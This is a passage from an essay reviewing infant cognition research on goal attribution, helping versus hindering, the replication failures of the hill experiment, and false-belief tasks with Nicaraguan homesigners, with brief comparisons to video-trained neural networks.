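Liu and Spelke extended the finding to six-month-olds in three experiments with 60 infants. They used curved paths that the infants had not seen before, and found that infants expected a jump that roughly matched the height of the obstacle more than a needlessly high one, so they were sensitive to how efficient a path was. A newer paper, *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, found the same basic effect in a control experiment for its study of helping. The 24 infants in the control, aged 12 months, looked longer when an agent made an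 unnecessary detour to its goal. The Bayes factor was 323.59, meaning that the data were over 300 times as probable if infants expected efficiency as if they did not.

An observer who assumes efficiency can also work out things that are out of sight. Any two of the action, the goal and the physical obstacles constrain the remaining one, and Csibra and colleagues tested whether 12-month-olds could fill it in:

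- A large ball follows a small one, which slips through a gap too narrow for its pursuer, so the large ball goes round. The infants never see it catch anything. When the experimenters widened the gap, infants looked longer if the large ball still took the long way round. When the small ball stopped, they looked longer if the large one travelled past it.
- A ball jumps while passing behind a screen that hides the ground below it. When the screen came away, infants looked longer if there was nothing there to jump over. Empty ground breaks no law of physics, so the only reason to expect an obstacle was the ball's behaviour.

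Infants respond similarly to human actors, which makes it less likely that the results depend on something peculiar to cartoons. In one study that Csibra reviews, 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a light by touching it with her forehead. Most later copied the gesture if her hands had been free, but only a minority did if she had been holding a blanket round her shoulders, presumably because she then had a reason not to use her hands and the infants did not.

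Some theories hold that infants recognise agents by self-propelled motion, which seems to be a useful clue but not a necessary one. Csibra found that 12-month-olds attributed goals more readily to balls that started moving by themselves, but also attributed goals to balls that something else had launched, provided the path was efficient. A leaf in the wind does not look much like it is pursuing a goal, because its path does not adjust to obstacles so that it keeps ending up in the same place.

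None of these experiments requires infants to attribute beliefs. The 1995 title credits infants with the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires. By 2003 Csibra was defending the weaker claim that infants take a "teleological stance", connecting an action to its outcome without supposing that the agent has any mental states. Infants can predict the ball's action from its goal and the obstacle alone, without supposing that the ball wants to reach its neighbour or believes the obstacle is solid. Attributing beliefs to the ball would change the prediction only if those beliefs were mistaken or incomplete, which they never are in the animation.

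### Inferring how much a goal is worth

To find out what people want, an observer has to allow for the effort each option would have taken. Someone who takes an apple from the table and leaves a banana on the far side of the room may not care much for bananas, but Liu (2021) points out that they may instead like both fruits equally and have taken the nearer one.

Liu, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues (2017) tested whether ten-month-olds infer how much an agent values a target from the effort it makes to reach it. The infants watched an agent reach two targets, one of which took more effort. The experimenters then made both targets equally easy to reach. Infants looked longer when the agent chose the target that had taken less effort, as if they had expected it to choose the other. *What's worth the effort*, an earlier version of the study, emphasises that the agent had approached the two objects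 equally often, so counting its visits would not have revealed a preference. The result also held when the researchers varied what made the action effortful, such as the length of the path or the steepness of a slope.

The reasoning resembles the inverse planning described earlier. An efficient agent acts only if it values the goal more than the effort of reaching it. Suppose it spends 2 units of effort on reaching A and 1 unit on reaching B, and an observer initially thought that the value of each was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 5 on the same scale. The observer can now infer that A's value is between 2 and 5 and B's is between 1 and 5. The observer's average estimates rise to 3.5 for A and 3 for B, and the probability that the agent values A more is 62.5%. The observer would learn more if the agent also refused to spend 2 units of effort on reaching B. B's value would then have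 to be less than 2, so the observer could be certain that the agent preferred A.

Infants might be using a much simpler rule, such as assuming that an agent likes whatever it works hard for. Varying the kind of effort shows that the rule isn't specific to high walls or long paths, but a crude general notion of effort would be enough to explain the results. Even that is a lot for a ten-month-old to know, and this sort of assumption rules out some of Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse explanations.

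### Three-month-olds who cannot yet reach

Ten-month-olds have spent months watching people and grabbing things, and could have learned about effort from either. A Medical Xpress report on the value study, *Ten-month-old infants determine the value of a goal* (2017), quoted Ullman on whether infants start as a blank slate, with a rudimentary understanding of goals and beliefs, or with all the machinery built in. Ullman and colleagues hoped that studying babies as young as three months might help answer this question.

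Three-month-olds cannot yet reach for an object and pick it up, and in Woodward's task they look equally long at both outcomes. One explanation is that infants understand a reach by relating it to their own reaches. In 2005 Jessica Sommerville, Woodward and Amy Needham fitted three-month-olds with mittens that stuck to toys, so that a swipe could pick one up. After some practice with the mittens, the infants responded to Woodward's task much as older infants do, while infants without the practice did not.

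If infants can understand other people's goals only after pursuing goals of their own, then a network that only watches film lacks experience it needs to learn about goals from film.

Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019), in *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, tested 152 three-month-olds in five experiments without requiring any practice at reaching. Infants watched a person reach over a barrier to an object, and then saw the same curved reach with the barrier gone. They looked longer at this now inefficient reach, but only in some conditions. By Spelke's account, it mattered whether the person's touch made the object light up. The effect disappeared when the researchers altered the film so that the object lit up without being touched.

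So three-month-olds can expect efficient action from someone whose movements they cannot yet make, if they see that the action changes something. This suggests another reading of the mitten experiment, in which the mittens may have shown infants that a hand can make things happen, as Liu's film did. Spelke reports that Woo and colleagues obtained a similar result for goals in 2021, when three-month-olds given the right evidence quickly learned which object a person was trying to get.

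Brain recordings also count against the idea that an infant must be able to perform an action to understand it. *Goal representation in the infant brain* reports that a region of the infant parietal cortex responds to the goals of actions that infants cannot perform themselves. Luo and Baillargeon's box has no limbs, so it is hard to see which of an infant's own movements could correspond to sliding across a stage. Reaching practice evidently helps infants to interpret hands, but it does not seem to be the only way to get the idea of a goal.

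### Newborns and newly hatched chicks

A three-month-old who has been awake for nine hours a day has had roughly 800 hours of visual experience. To find out what comes before learning, researchers test newborns or control what a young animal sees from birth or hatching.

Eleanor Gibson's experiments on depth, which Spelke retells, illustrate controlled rearing. Gibson and colleagues raised rats in the dark and put them on a platform above a sheet of glass, with a surface just beneath the glass on one side and far below it on the other. The rats avoided the apparent drop on their first exposure to light. Cats raised in the dark walked onto both sides at first and started avoiding the drop only as their sight improved over several days, even though their experience on the glass should have taught them that it was safe. An ability can therefore appear late without being learned, so infants who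 pass a test at six months but not at three have not necessarily learned the answer in between.

The simplest test for agents is whether a newborn prefers to look at things that move like animals. *When shapes are more than shapes*, a review of research on animacy, lists preferences for faces, eyes and biological motion, the characteristic way a living body moves. Newborns a couple of days old also orient towards plain shapes that start moving by themselves or change speed. Csibra describes a study in which 17 newborns aged one to five days saw one face looking straight at them and another looking away. Fifteen looked longer at the face that looked at them.

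These preferences extend beyond humans. Spelke reports that newborns attend to a hen's walk as much as to a person's, and that the direct gaze of a monkey or a sheep attracts them as much as a human's. Babies are unlikely to have learned such a preference in a maternity ward, where they see people but no hens.

A two-day-old baby has already spent two days around people, so chicks allow a stricter test. They can walk soon after hatching, so an experimenter can keep a chick in darkness until the test and then see what it walks towards. In 2005 Giorgio Vallortigara, Lucia Regolin and Fabio Marconato showed moving points of light to chicks kept this way. The chicks preferred points that moved like the joints of a walking hen to points that did not move like an animal, though they approached points that moved like a cat just as readily. In 2010 Elena Mascalzoni, Regolin and Vallortigara showed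 newly hatched chicks an animation in which one shape started moving by itself and knocked into another, which then moved off. When the chicks later had to choose between the two shapes, they tended to approach the one that had started moving by itself.

Reid, a commentator on Spelke's work, suggested that human fetuses might learn something from light that reaches them in the womb. Spelke replies in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know* (2024) that this can play only a limited role, because most chick studies keep the animals in darkness before and after hatching, and the chicks perceive the world at least as well as newborn babies do.

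An animal can approach something that moves by itself without working out its goals. An inherited attraction to changes of speed would help a chick find its mother even if the chick attributed no goals to anything. Kinzler and Spelke, in an earlier review, cite studies in which newborns and newly hatched chicks used the direction of an agent's gaze to interpret its actions, which is slightly closer to attributing goals. But the best evidence of goal attribution comes from infants who have been watching people for months, while the evidence from before any relevant experience concerns detecting agents.

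### Spelke's core agent system

In *What Babies Know*, Spelke (2022) proposes that infants inherit an agent system, one of at least six systems of core knowledge. It represents the movements of people and animals using four connected ideas: agents cause changes in the world, they direct their actions at goals, their actions take effort, and they make more effort for goals they value more. Spelke suggests that the system may work as a generative model, an internal simulation of how efficient agents act. The simulation could be run forwards to predict an agent's action or in reverse to infer its goal, as in inverse planning.

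The system leaves out nearly everything specific to human beings, including what a person looks like and what people usually want. Three-month-olds do not even expect a reach to be directed at an object rather than a place, though they can learn a particular person's goal. The system also omits social action. After watching two people turn to face each other in conversation, ten-month-olds expect them to turn the other way when they change sides, but younger infants do not. Spelke assigns social beings, who share attention and feelings, to a different core system, and proposes that infants start combining the two systems at around ten months with the help of language. Infants' interest in characters who help others may be an earlier exception.

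Spelke uses the term "core knowledge" for something between perception and belief. It represents things that nobody can directly see, such as an agent's intention, but it works automatically and unconsciously, as perception does. Spelke expects a core knowledge system to appear early in life and to persist in adults with the same abilities and limits. It should also be evolutionarily ancient, which researchers check by looking for it in distantly related animals. It should deal with abstract properties of one kind of thing, and an individual's explicit beliefs should not affect how it works.

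Spelke argues that these marks go together, so a system with some of them probably has the rest. She reasons that a system people share with fish or birds is ancient and has had to work in very different habitats and bodies, so it must represent things at a general level. The idea of a plant, for example, is useful to more species than the idea of a coconut. To survive hundreds of millions of years of changes elsewhere in the brain, the system also had to keep working without interference from newer parts.

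This is plausible, but it relies partly on evidence about other systems. The research on places, objects and number is the most extensive, and it supplied the criteria for core knowledge. Spelke presents the agent system more tentatively, as a hypothesis built on those better-studied cases, and describes it as "at least partly innate". Experiments on newborns and chicks support the idea of an inherited agent detector. The claim that concepts of cost and value are also inherited depends more on studies of older infants and on the argument that the marks of core knowledge occur together.

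### Looking times and development

All the habituation experiments assume that infants look longer at what they did not expect. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) challenged this assumption for a famous experiment in which a screen rotated through a space that a hidden block should have occupied. They familiarised 52 infants aged five and a half months with a rotating screen and no block, over either three or seven trials. Infants given fewer trials were more likely to prefer the rotation they had already seen. Bogartz and colleagues concluded that infants in the original study had been responding to what was familiar or new, and that the study provided no evidence that infants know about solid objects.

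Neither a preference for novelty nor a preference for familiarity fits all of Gergely and Csibra's results. A preference for novelty predicts the opposite of what they found, since infants looked longer at the jump they already knew. A preference for familiarity fits that result, but it should also have made infants in the control group look longer at the familiar jump, and they did not. Woodward's result is easier to explain without goals, because infants might simply notice a new toy more than a new arm movement. Her comparison with a rod makes that explanation less likely, though infants may also find a rod duller to watch and remember less of what they saw.

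Other measures give some support to the looking-time findings. Applin and Kibbe (2019) describe an experiment in which 11-month-olds saw an agent repeatedly prefer one object, and then looked towards that object's location before the agent began to reach. Infants who anticipate a reach are not just reacting to an unexpected outcome. Spelke also argues that looking is a form of exploration and should be taken seriously, and that studies of reaching, or of walking in young animals, support much of what looking times suggest. However, her best examples concern objects, and the evidence on how young infants understand agents still comes largely from looking.

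Other critics object to sorting abilities into innate and learned at all. In their commentary on Spelke's book, Moore and Lewkowicz describe her theory as non-developmental. They argue that every trait develops through an interaction of genes and surroundings that starts long before birth. They define learning broadly, as any functional change that results from experience, so an ability present at birth may already have a history of learning. In their view, calling it "core" merely excuses psychologists from finding out how it develops. They also point out that a rearing experiment can exclude only the experiences the experimenter withheld, since a chick raised in the dark still feels, hears and moves.

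Spelke replies that an experience can change how someone thinks without that change being learned, as when a fall causes a concussion. She proposes calling a system learned if it is shaped by informative encounters with the things it represents, and innate if it already works at the first such encounter. Researchers could never show that anything is innate if they had to exclude every possible influence, because no animal can live without any stimulation.

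The critics are right that the word "innate" explains very little by itself, but whether or not the chick's preference is innate, it does not come from testimony. A chick that has never seen anything move has had no informative encounter with an agent, and no one has told it about agents. Its preference may come from its genes, from warmth and movement in the egg, or from some interaction of these.

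### Evolution as a third source

Two of the five abilities, detecting agents and attributing simple goals, therefore don't require testimony. Infants do both before they can understand what anyone says about agents or goals, and chicks, which never receive testimony, can detect agents to some extent. This leaves open whether a learner could acquire these abilities from sights and sounds alone, because evolution is also a source of knowledge.

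V-JEPA 2 trained on a million hours of video, over a thousand times as much as a three-month-old has seen. If infants can do more with their 800 hours, they may have a better learning method, a better starting point, or both. The chick experiments suggest a better starting point. Depriving a chick of more of the relevant experience makes its success stronger evidence against testimony as the source of the ability, but it also makes the experiment less informative about what experience teaches.

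Infants also have bodies and caregivers. A hungry baby has a goal before she has seen anyone else pursue one, and a baby who kicks a blanket learns that some movements take effort. Caregivers bring their faces close, look straight at her and react to what she does. Even without speaking, they select what she sees far more helpfully than a camera pointed out of a window would. Machine versions of Woodward's task can remove the body, the caregivers and the inheritance.

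Spelke cites recordings from fetal mice in which activity in the retina, before the eyes have seen anything, resembles the flow of images that a moving animal would later see. The developing brain seems to produce its own practice material. Spelke speculates that similar activity might prepare infants for objects and other things they have not yet met. Nobody has shown that it does so for agents. But if something like this is true, part of what evolution supplies is training rather than finished concepts, and built-in structure and learning are less distinct than either side of the debate tends to claim.

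Whatever evolution contributed to the idea of an agent came from the world, not from testimony. The ancestors of chicks and babies did more than watch predators, mates and rivals. They were eaten, or they escaped and had young, and natural selection acted on those outcomes. A network trained to predict film only has to predict what happens next, and its training penalises a wrong guess about a fox the same as a wrong guess about the grass. Even a very large amount of film may therefore not teach it the same idea of an agent.

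## Infant experiments on helping, hindering and danger

To recognise help, an observer has to work out what one agent is trying to do, and then whether another agent's action makes it easier. An infant who expects a ball to take the shortest path to its goal may still be unable to do this, because it requires judging one agent's action by another agent's goal. Most experiments on helping also test whether infants like the helper, which brings them closer to value judgements than any experiment on simple goals.

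### The hill experiment

In 2007 the psychologists Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed six- and ten-month-old infants a puppet show about the Climber, a red wooden circle with plastic eyes. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) describes the show in detail. The Climber moved easily up a gentle slope, then tried twice to get up a steep one and slid back. On its third try, either a Helper came from below and pushed it to the top, where it bounced up and down as if pleased, or a Hinderer came from above and pushed it down, and it rolled end over end to the bottom. The experimenters alternated the two events until the infants lost interest, then offered them both characters and recorded which one they reached for. All 12 of the six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds chose the Helper.

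The infants might just have liked upward movement, so Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed other infants the same pushes with a block in place of the Climber. The block had no eyes and never moved by itself, so it had no goal for anyone to help or hinder. These infants chose the two pushing characters equally often.

Damian Scarf and colleagues noticed that the two events also differed in that the Climber bounced only after the Helper's push. They made their own version of the show and varied where the Climber bounced. Ten-month-olds chose the Helper when the Climber bounced at the top, chose the Hinderer when it bounced at the bottom, and had no preference when it bounced in both places. These results suggest that infants liked whichever character they associated with an entertaining movement.

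Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom replied that Scarf's Climber hardly seemed to be trying to climb. Its pupils were loose, so gravity made it look downhill for much of the show. It moved at the same speed up and down, and it kept rising between the Helper's pushes as if it did not need help. They argued that infants who could not tell what the Climber wanted could not recognise the pushes as help, and may have based their choice on the bouncing instead.

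Hamlin showed 48 infants aged 6 to 11 months either the 2007 videos or Scarf's. In both sets, the Climber bounced after the Helper's push. Of the infants who saw the 2007 videos, 20 out of 24 chose the Helper, compared with 9 out of 24 who saw Scarf's. Bouncing was evidently not enough to make infants choose the Helper, but the two sets differed in too many ways to show what was. In a second experiment, Hamlin made new videos in which the Climber either looked uphill and never bounced, or bounced but had loose eyes. Infants preferred the Helper only when the Climber looked uphill. If this result is right, infants' response to the same push depends on whether they can identify a goal it serves.

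### Attempts to repeat the result

Other laboratories have had much less success. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, repeated a puppet show from Hamlin and Wynn (2011). A puppet struggles to open a transparent box with a rattle inside, and another puppet either helps lift the lid or slams it shut. In the original study, 75% of nine-month-olds chose the helper. Salvadori and colleagues followed the published method as closely as they could and found no significant preference. A different team at the same laboratory tried again with detailed advice from Hamlin, including a script for offering the puppets, and the infants split evenly.

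Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment with animations made by Hamlin and Brandon Woo. Hamlin also watched recordings of their practice sessions and confirmed that the procedure was close enough to the original. Of 32 infants, 16 chose the helper. The Bayes factor of 4.6 is moderate evidence for no preference. Scarf would have predicted this result, because the Climber in these animations comes to rest at the end of each event without bouncing. But in Woo and Hamlin's own laboratory, 23 of 32 infants shown the same animations had chosen the helper.

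The largest test was a project of ManyBabies, a consortium that runs the same infant experiment in many laboratories. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca and colleagues (2025) report that 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants with the hill scenario and obtained usable data from 567. In the version with a Climber, 49.34% of infants chose the Helper. In the version with an inanimate object, 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from chance, and the difference between them was not significant.

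| Experiment | Scenario | Age in months | Chose the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom | Hill | 6 and 10 | 26 of 28 (93%) |
| Hamlin, 2007 videos | Hill | 6 to 11 | 20 of 24 (83%) |
| Salvadori and colleagues, first attempt | Box | 9 | 15 of 24 (63%) |
| Salvadori and colleagues, second attempt | Box | 9 | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Schlingloff and colleagues | Hill | 14 to 16 | 16 of 32 (50%) |
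| Lucca and colleagues | Hill | 5.5 to 10.5 | 49% |

If about half of the 567 infants saw the version with a Climber, the margin of error on the last figure is about six percentage points either way. A weak preference is therefore possible, but not one near the 93% reported in 2007. Other findings also suggest that the early figures were too high. Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian combined 26 published and unpublished studies and found an overall preference for helpers. But Schlingloff and colleagues note that this analysis also found larger effects in research by Hamlin and collaborators than in research by independent laboratories. Margoni and Surian warned that laboratories may have left negative results unpublished.

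A null result from one scenario does not show that infants are indifferent to helping. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), including Hamlin, look back on ten years of ManyBabies projects. They say it is difficult to tell whether the hill result reflects infants' real preferences, the method that all 37 laboratories used, or something else, such as an unknown effect of the COVID-19 pandemic. Testing more infants makes an average more precise but does not correct a poor measure.

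### Newborns who look longer at helping

Some of the more recent positive results come from studies that measure where infants look. Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025), in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, tested babies about five days old at a hospital in Catania, Sicily. Each baby sat on a parent's lap 30 centimetres from a screen that repeatedly played two short animations side by side, for two periods of up to a minute each. The characters were plain grey balls without faces.

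In the first experiment, newborns saw two animations. In one, a ball approached a second ball, and in the other it came near and then backed away. The newborns looked at the approach for 44.5 seconds on average and at the avoidance for 25.1 seconds. A control group saw the same movements by the first ball, but the second ball lay still throughout. These babies looked at the two animations for almost exactly the same time.

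The second experiment was a simplified version of the hill. A ball halfway up a slope made two small movements towards the top and fell back each time, and then another ball pushed it either up or down. Newborns looked at helping for 45.6 seconds and at hindering for 30.1 seconds, and 14 of the 18 looked longer at helping. In the control group, where the ball on the slope was inert, only 6 of 18 babies looked longer at the upward push. A third experiment, which Geraci and colleagues registered in advance, repeated the helping and hindering animations with 18 more newborns and got nearly the same result, with 14 again looking longer at helping. The researchers had also planned to repeat the control but could not, because the first author moved to another university and lost access to newborns.

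The missing control matters because movement alone can draw newborns to one side. In the second experiment, babies in the control group looked longer at the downward push during the first minute, by 22.8 seconds to 12.9. In this case, movement drew them away from the animation that matched helping. The groups were also small, as in 2007, when a study of 28 infants found a far stronger effect that 37 laboratories later failed to replicate.

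Even if the result holds up, a simpler preference might explain it. In the helping animation, the second ball continues the upward movement that the first ball began, and in the hindering animation it reverses that movement. Newborns who liked to see two things move in the same direction would look longer at helping, even if they had no idea that one ball wanted to reach the top. Geraci and colleagues accept that their newborns may have responded to this alignment, and that they cannot say whether the preference is moral or only social. They do argue convincingly that babies this young can hardly have learned it. People approach newborns to feed and cuddle them but also to prick their heels for blood tests, so approach has not been reliably pleasant, and newborns are very unlikely to have seen anyone pushed up a hill.

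Woo and Hamlin also reported a positive result with older infants in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026). The infants watched recorded puppet shows at home over Zoom. A puppet dropped its ball, and one of two other puppets either gave it back or took it away. When those two later appeared together, the infants looked longer at the one that had always helped.

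In two further experiments, the same study found only limited evidence of this preference when some characters behaved one way four times and the opposite way once. When the exception came last, infants looked longer at the more helpful character by one of the planned analyses but not by the others, and they showed no surprise at the change. When the exception came first, they showed no preference. Adults who learn that a kind person was once unkind revise their opinion, often by too much, but these infants (141 across the three experiments) seem not to have formed a stable opinion of any character whose behaviour was even slightly mixed.

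### What reaching and looking can each miss

To reach for the helper, an infant has to remember which character did what, recognise the helper in a new setting, and control an arm. Schlingloff and colleagues wondered whether their infants had failed to connect the cardboard figures with the animated characters on the screen, although infants in several other studies had managed it. Habits can also interfere, as in the second attempt by Salvadori and colleagues, where 17 of 24 infants chose the puppet on their right. Each infant makes only one choice, and many make none, so much information is lost. Looking requires no arm control, can be measured in seconds rather than as a single choice, and works from birth. In Hamlin and Wynn's 2011 study, five-month-olds reached for a puppet that had returned a ball, while three-month-olds, who can't yet reach, looked longer at it.

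Reaching is better evidence of liking than looking is. A baby who grabs one puppet and leaves the other has at least approached it, whereas people of all ages stare at things they dislike. McMillan and colleagues list surprise, interest, confusion and preference as possible reasons for a longer look, and few experiments can distinguish between them. Researchers who study efficient action interpret a longer look as surprise, while Geraci and colleagues interpret it as preference. Each interpretation may be right for its own experiment, but newborns could in principle have looked longer at helping because they found it harder to understand.

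An experimenter who measures only how long infants look can also miss a difference that shows in what they reach for. The infants in Hamlin's study who chose the Helper 20 times out of 24 had watched the stage for almost as long after hindering events (6.5 seconds) as after helping events (6.8 seconds). The newborns, by contrast, looked much longer at helping, perhaps because the two animations played at once and competed for their attention.

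Neither measure amounts to a value judgement. An infant might reach for a helper because helpers are useful to have nearby, without judging the helper to be good. Researchers have tried to test more directly for moral judgement by varying the characters' intentions. Schlingloff and colleagues review studies in which infants in their first year preferred deliberate helpers over accidental ones, accidental hinderers over deliberate ones, and a character who tried and failed to help over one who tried and failed to hinder. Infants have also preferred a character who obstructed a previous hinderer over one who helped it. Adults would describe these choices in terms of blame and what the characters deserve. However, most of this evidence comes from infants' choices between characters, and it builds on a basic preference for helpers that independent laboratories have struggled to replicate.

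### Danger to another agent

A hindered Climber fails to get what it wants, but nothing else bad happens to it. *Dangerous Ground* (Liu, Pepe and colleagues, 2022) tested whether infants understand that another agent could get hurt, which is closer to harm in the ordinary sense. Earlier experiments had varied how much effort an agent spent to reach a goal. Liu and colleagues kept the effort constant and varied how far the agent would fall if it slipped.

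In the first experiment, 32 infants aged 13 months saw a ball roll into three trenches. It stayed intact in the shallow one, broke into five pieces in the medium one and shattered into a hundred in the deep one. The infants then watched an animated character jump over trenches to reach two targets. For one target it jumped the shallow trench but refused the medium one, and for the other it jumped the medium trench but refused the deep one. All the jumps were the same length and followed the same path, and the character never fell. Finally, the trenches disappeared and the character chose between the targets. Infants looked for 24.6 seconds when it chose the target it had risked less to reach, and 21.5 seconds when it chose the other. They seem to have inferred that the character cared more about the target it had risked a longer fall to reach.

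Two more experiments found that infants expect an agent to choose the less dangerous option. In one, the infants never saw anything break, so they could not have learned during the session that deeper trenches cause more damage. The three experiments included 104 infants aged 12 to 15 months. Liu and colleagues also tested 102 ten-month-olds, who did not succeed consistently, although infants of that age had passed a similar test that varied effort instead of danger. Liu and colleagues had chosen older infants for the first experiment because experience of walking and falling may help infants learn about danger, and ten-month-olds have little of it.

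The infants had to take into account a fall that never happened. The jumps succeeded, and the character moved the same way whether a jump was dangerous or safe, so only the depth of the trench indicated how bad a fall would be. A judgement of harm needs a similar comparison, between what happened to someone and what would have happened otherwise. But the infants could also have inferred the character's preference by treating depth as just another thing that agents avoid, like a high wall, without any idea of injury.

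Infants' own fear of heights probably provides part of this knowledge. Spelke recounts that in Eleanor Gibson's experiments with a sheet of glass over a drop, crawling infants usually refused to cross the deep side, even when a parent called them, tapped the glass and assured them it was safe. Their caution cannot have come from what the parent was saying at that moment. Testimony is harder to rule out when infants judge danger to someone else, because by 12 to 15 months they understand some words and have probably heard many warnings near stairs. Still, nobody had told them how an animated character should weigh the danger of a trench against the value of reaching a target.

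Some simpler reactions to harm or distress appear much earlier. Geraci and colleagues cite studies in which newborns became more upset at another newborn's cry than at a recording of their own. They also cite a study in which female chicks with no relevant visual experience seemed to avoid an aggressor more than its victim. A chick can avoid an attacker without having a concept of harm, and a baby may find another baby's cry unpleasant without knowing that anyone is suffering. Even so, both reactions give a young animal a reason to treat harmful events differently from harmless ones before it has learned what the harmful ones have in common.

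### Spelke and Hamlin on social goals

Spelke and Hamlin agree that infants start life with inherited abilities for understanding others, but disagree about whether these include an understanding of helping. Spelke describes two core systems, one for understanding agents and one for understanding social beings. Helping someone open a box involves both, since the helper acts on the box for the other person's sake. Spelke holds that the two systems compete for attention, so until about ten months an infant can think of someone as an agent or as a companion but not as both at once. In her account, infants then begin to see people as social agents, whose actions on objects can have social purposes.

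Spelke suspects that language learning causes this. By about nine months, infants probably take a phrase like "Look, a duck" as an invitation to share an experience of the duck, so the phrase connects a person, a social purpose and an object. Words are also compact, which could let a child hold together two ideas that would otherwise crowd each other out. But Spelke calls the question open. Language learning might instead reflect a change in social understanding that has another cause.

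Hamlin replied in *Core morality?* (2023) that infants younger than ten months already understand social goals and intentions. Spelke had suggested that the younger infants in these experiments might choose the Helper because they like imitators. A helper usually copies the character in need, as when the Climber tries to go up and the Helper goes up with it. Several results count against this explanation. When the Climber's eyes were loose, the character that pushed it up matched its movements just as well, yet infants did not prefer that character. In other experiments, six- and ten-month-olds preferred a character that pushed the Climber uphill to one that made the same movement alone.

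Some of the evidence against imitation comes from Spelke's own laboratory. In *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (2023), Woo and Spelke led eight-month-olds to infer that an agent wanted either to open a particular box or to get a particular toy. One character then helped with that goal, and another acted in a way that would have served the other goal. The infants preferred the first character, even when its movements resembled the agent's less closely than the second character's did. Woo and Spelke had reported in 2022 that eight-month-olds also preferred a character who wrongly believed it was helping to one who helped without knowing it. If that result is reliable, infants combine the concepts of belief, goal and helping before they can understand a sentence about any of them.

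Spelke now grants that some young infants choose helpers who do not imitate, but says the reasons for their choices are unclear. After watching someone fail repeatedly, infants may see whoever finishes the job as more capable rather than kinder. They may also find a character interesting because it sometimes deals with objects and sometimes with other characters. Competence does not easily explain why infants prefer failed helpers to failed hinderers, since neither succeeds. Spelke's argument about intentions is stronger. Someone who pushes a climber uphill may want to help or may want the climber out of the way, and a system as close to perception as core knowledge could not easily tell which, because the push looks the same. The experiment with the loose eyes does not answer this argument, because its scenes looked different to the infants.

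The failed replications weaken Hamlin's case, since much of it depends on infants' choices of characters, but they do not establish Spelke's timetable. The infants tested by Schlingloff and colleagues were about 15 months old and by that timetable should have had the concept of a social agent for months, yet they had no preference either. They may have understood the helping and not cared which figure they got. The newborn study favours Hamlin over Spelke only if the babies saw one ball as helping another. A preference for balls that move in agreement would fit Spelke's system for social beings just as well.

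If Hamlin is right, infants do not need testimony to recognise help and hindrance. They might not need to learn from what they see either, since Hamlin thinks that evolution supplied part of the ability. The newborn study, which Hamlin co-authored, supports that possibility. A network that starts from random values has no evolved ability, so Hamlin's evidence gives little reason to expect it to recognise helping after training on film.

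Spelke's view makes language much more important, but it does not imply that children learn what helping is by hearing people describe it. "Look, a duck" is testimony about a duck, but on this account it gives the child a way to combine ideas that core knowledge already supplies, and practice at being someone's partner in conversation. Critics have asked how the first speakers got the concept of a social agent if children acquire it from people who already have it. They also point out that many birds and mammals bring food to their young, and it would be strange if none of these animals could recognise an act of giving.

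Spelke allows that a learner without language could get part of the way to the concept of a social agent. Ordinary learning from experience could teach an infant that certain actions on objects tend to come before or after certain social gestures, such as a smile after someone hands over a toy. Spelke considers this a weaker understanding than the full concept, though it may still influence which people infants like. A network could learn the same kind of regularity by predicting film. To find out whether a child needs other people's language to get further, Spelke looks to deaf children who invent their own signs because their hearing parents do not sign. Spelke concedes that if those children come to understand an act such as giving a present, then the understanding depends on having a language, which children can invent without being taught.

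## People who grew up without a shared language or without sight

Most children watch people and hear talk about them at the same time, so it is hard to tell which of the two taught them that people have wants and beliefs. Some people grow up with much more of one than the other. A deaf person whose family does not sign may watch others for decades while understanding hardly anything they say, and should still have any ability that can be learned by watching alone. Someone blind from birth hears as much talk as anyone but never sees a face or a gesture, and should have any ability that can be learned from talk and the other senses.

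### Four homesigners in Nicaragua

Over 90% of deaf children have hearing parents who do not know a sign language. Most of these children eventually encounter a sign language or get help with speech, but some in poorer countries get neither. Those children communicate in homesign, a system of gestures that they largely invent themselves. Their relatives use it only with them and never fully share it.

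People evidently don't need an inherited language to think about agents. According to *From iconic handshapes to grammatical contrasts*, adult homesigners as a group mark the difference between events that someone brings about and events that just happen, much as users of established sign languages do. In *Thematic roles*, Rissman and Majid (2019) reviewed research on adults, infants, many languages and newly formed sign languages, and found strong evidence that people everywhere tend to distinguish whoever acts from whatever the action affects.

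Beliefs seem harder. In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, Gagne and Coppola (2017) tested four Nicaraguan homesigners aged 26 to 35, who had fairly typical social and working lives but at most a year and a half of school. They compared them with six deaf adults who had helped create Nicaraguan Sign Language as children and spent about ten years in school, and with eight hearing adults who had spoken Spanish from birth but had little or no schooling.

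Three of the tasks required people to think about a view or an image that differed from what was in front of them:

- The experimenter held two photographs back to back, such as a cat and a cap, and asked what each of them could see. Everyone answered correctly.
- A toy truck or a mug stood on a turntable, and participants chose the photograph that matched the experimenter's view of it. They were right about three-quarters of the time, where guessing would give a quarter, and the groups did not differ.
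- The experimenter took an instant photograph of a toy duck on a chair, laid it face down and replaced the duck with a truck. Everyone who took this test knew that the photograph would show the duck.

The false-belief tasks used as little language as possible. Participants chose the best of three plates, which held one, two and four biscuits, and discovered that the four biscuits were ceramic. They also matched a matchbox to a candle or some cigarettes, then opened it and found a key. A newcomer who had seen none of this then faced the same choices, and participants earned a little money for each choice they predicted correctly. To pass, participants had to predict that the newcomer would make the same mistakes they had just made.

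| Group | Passed with the biscuits | Passed with the matchbox |
|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First signers of Nicaraguan Sign Language | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Unschooled Spanish speakers | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

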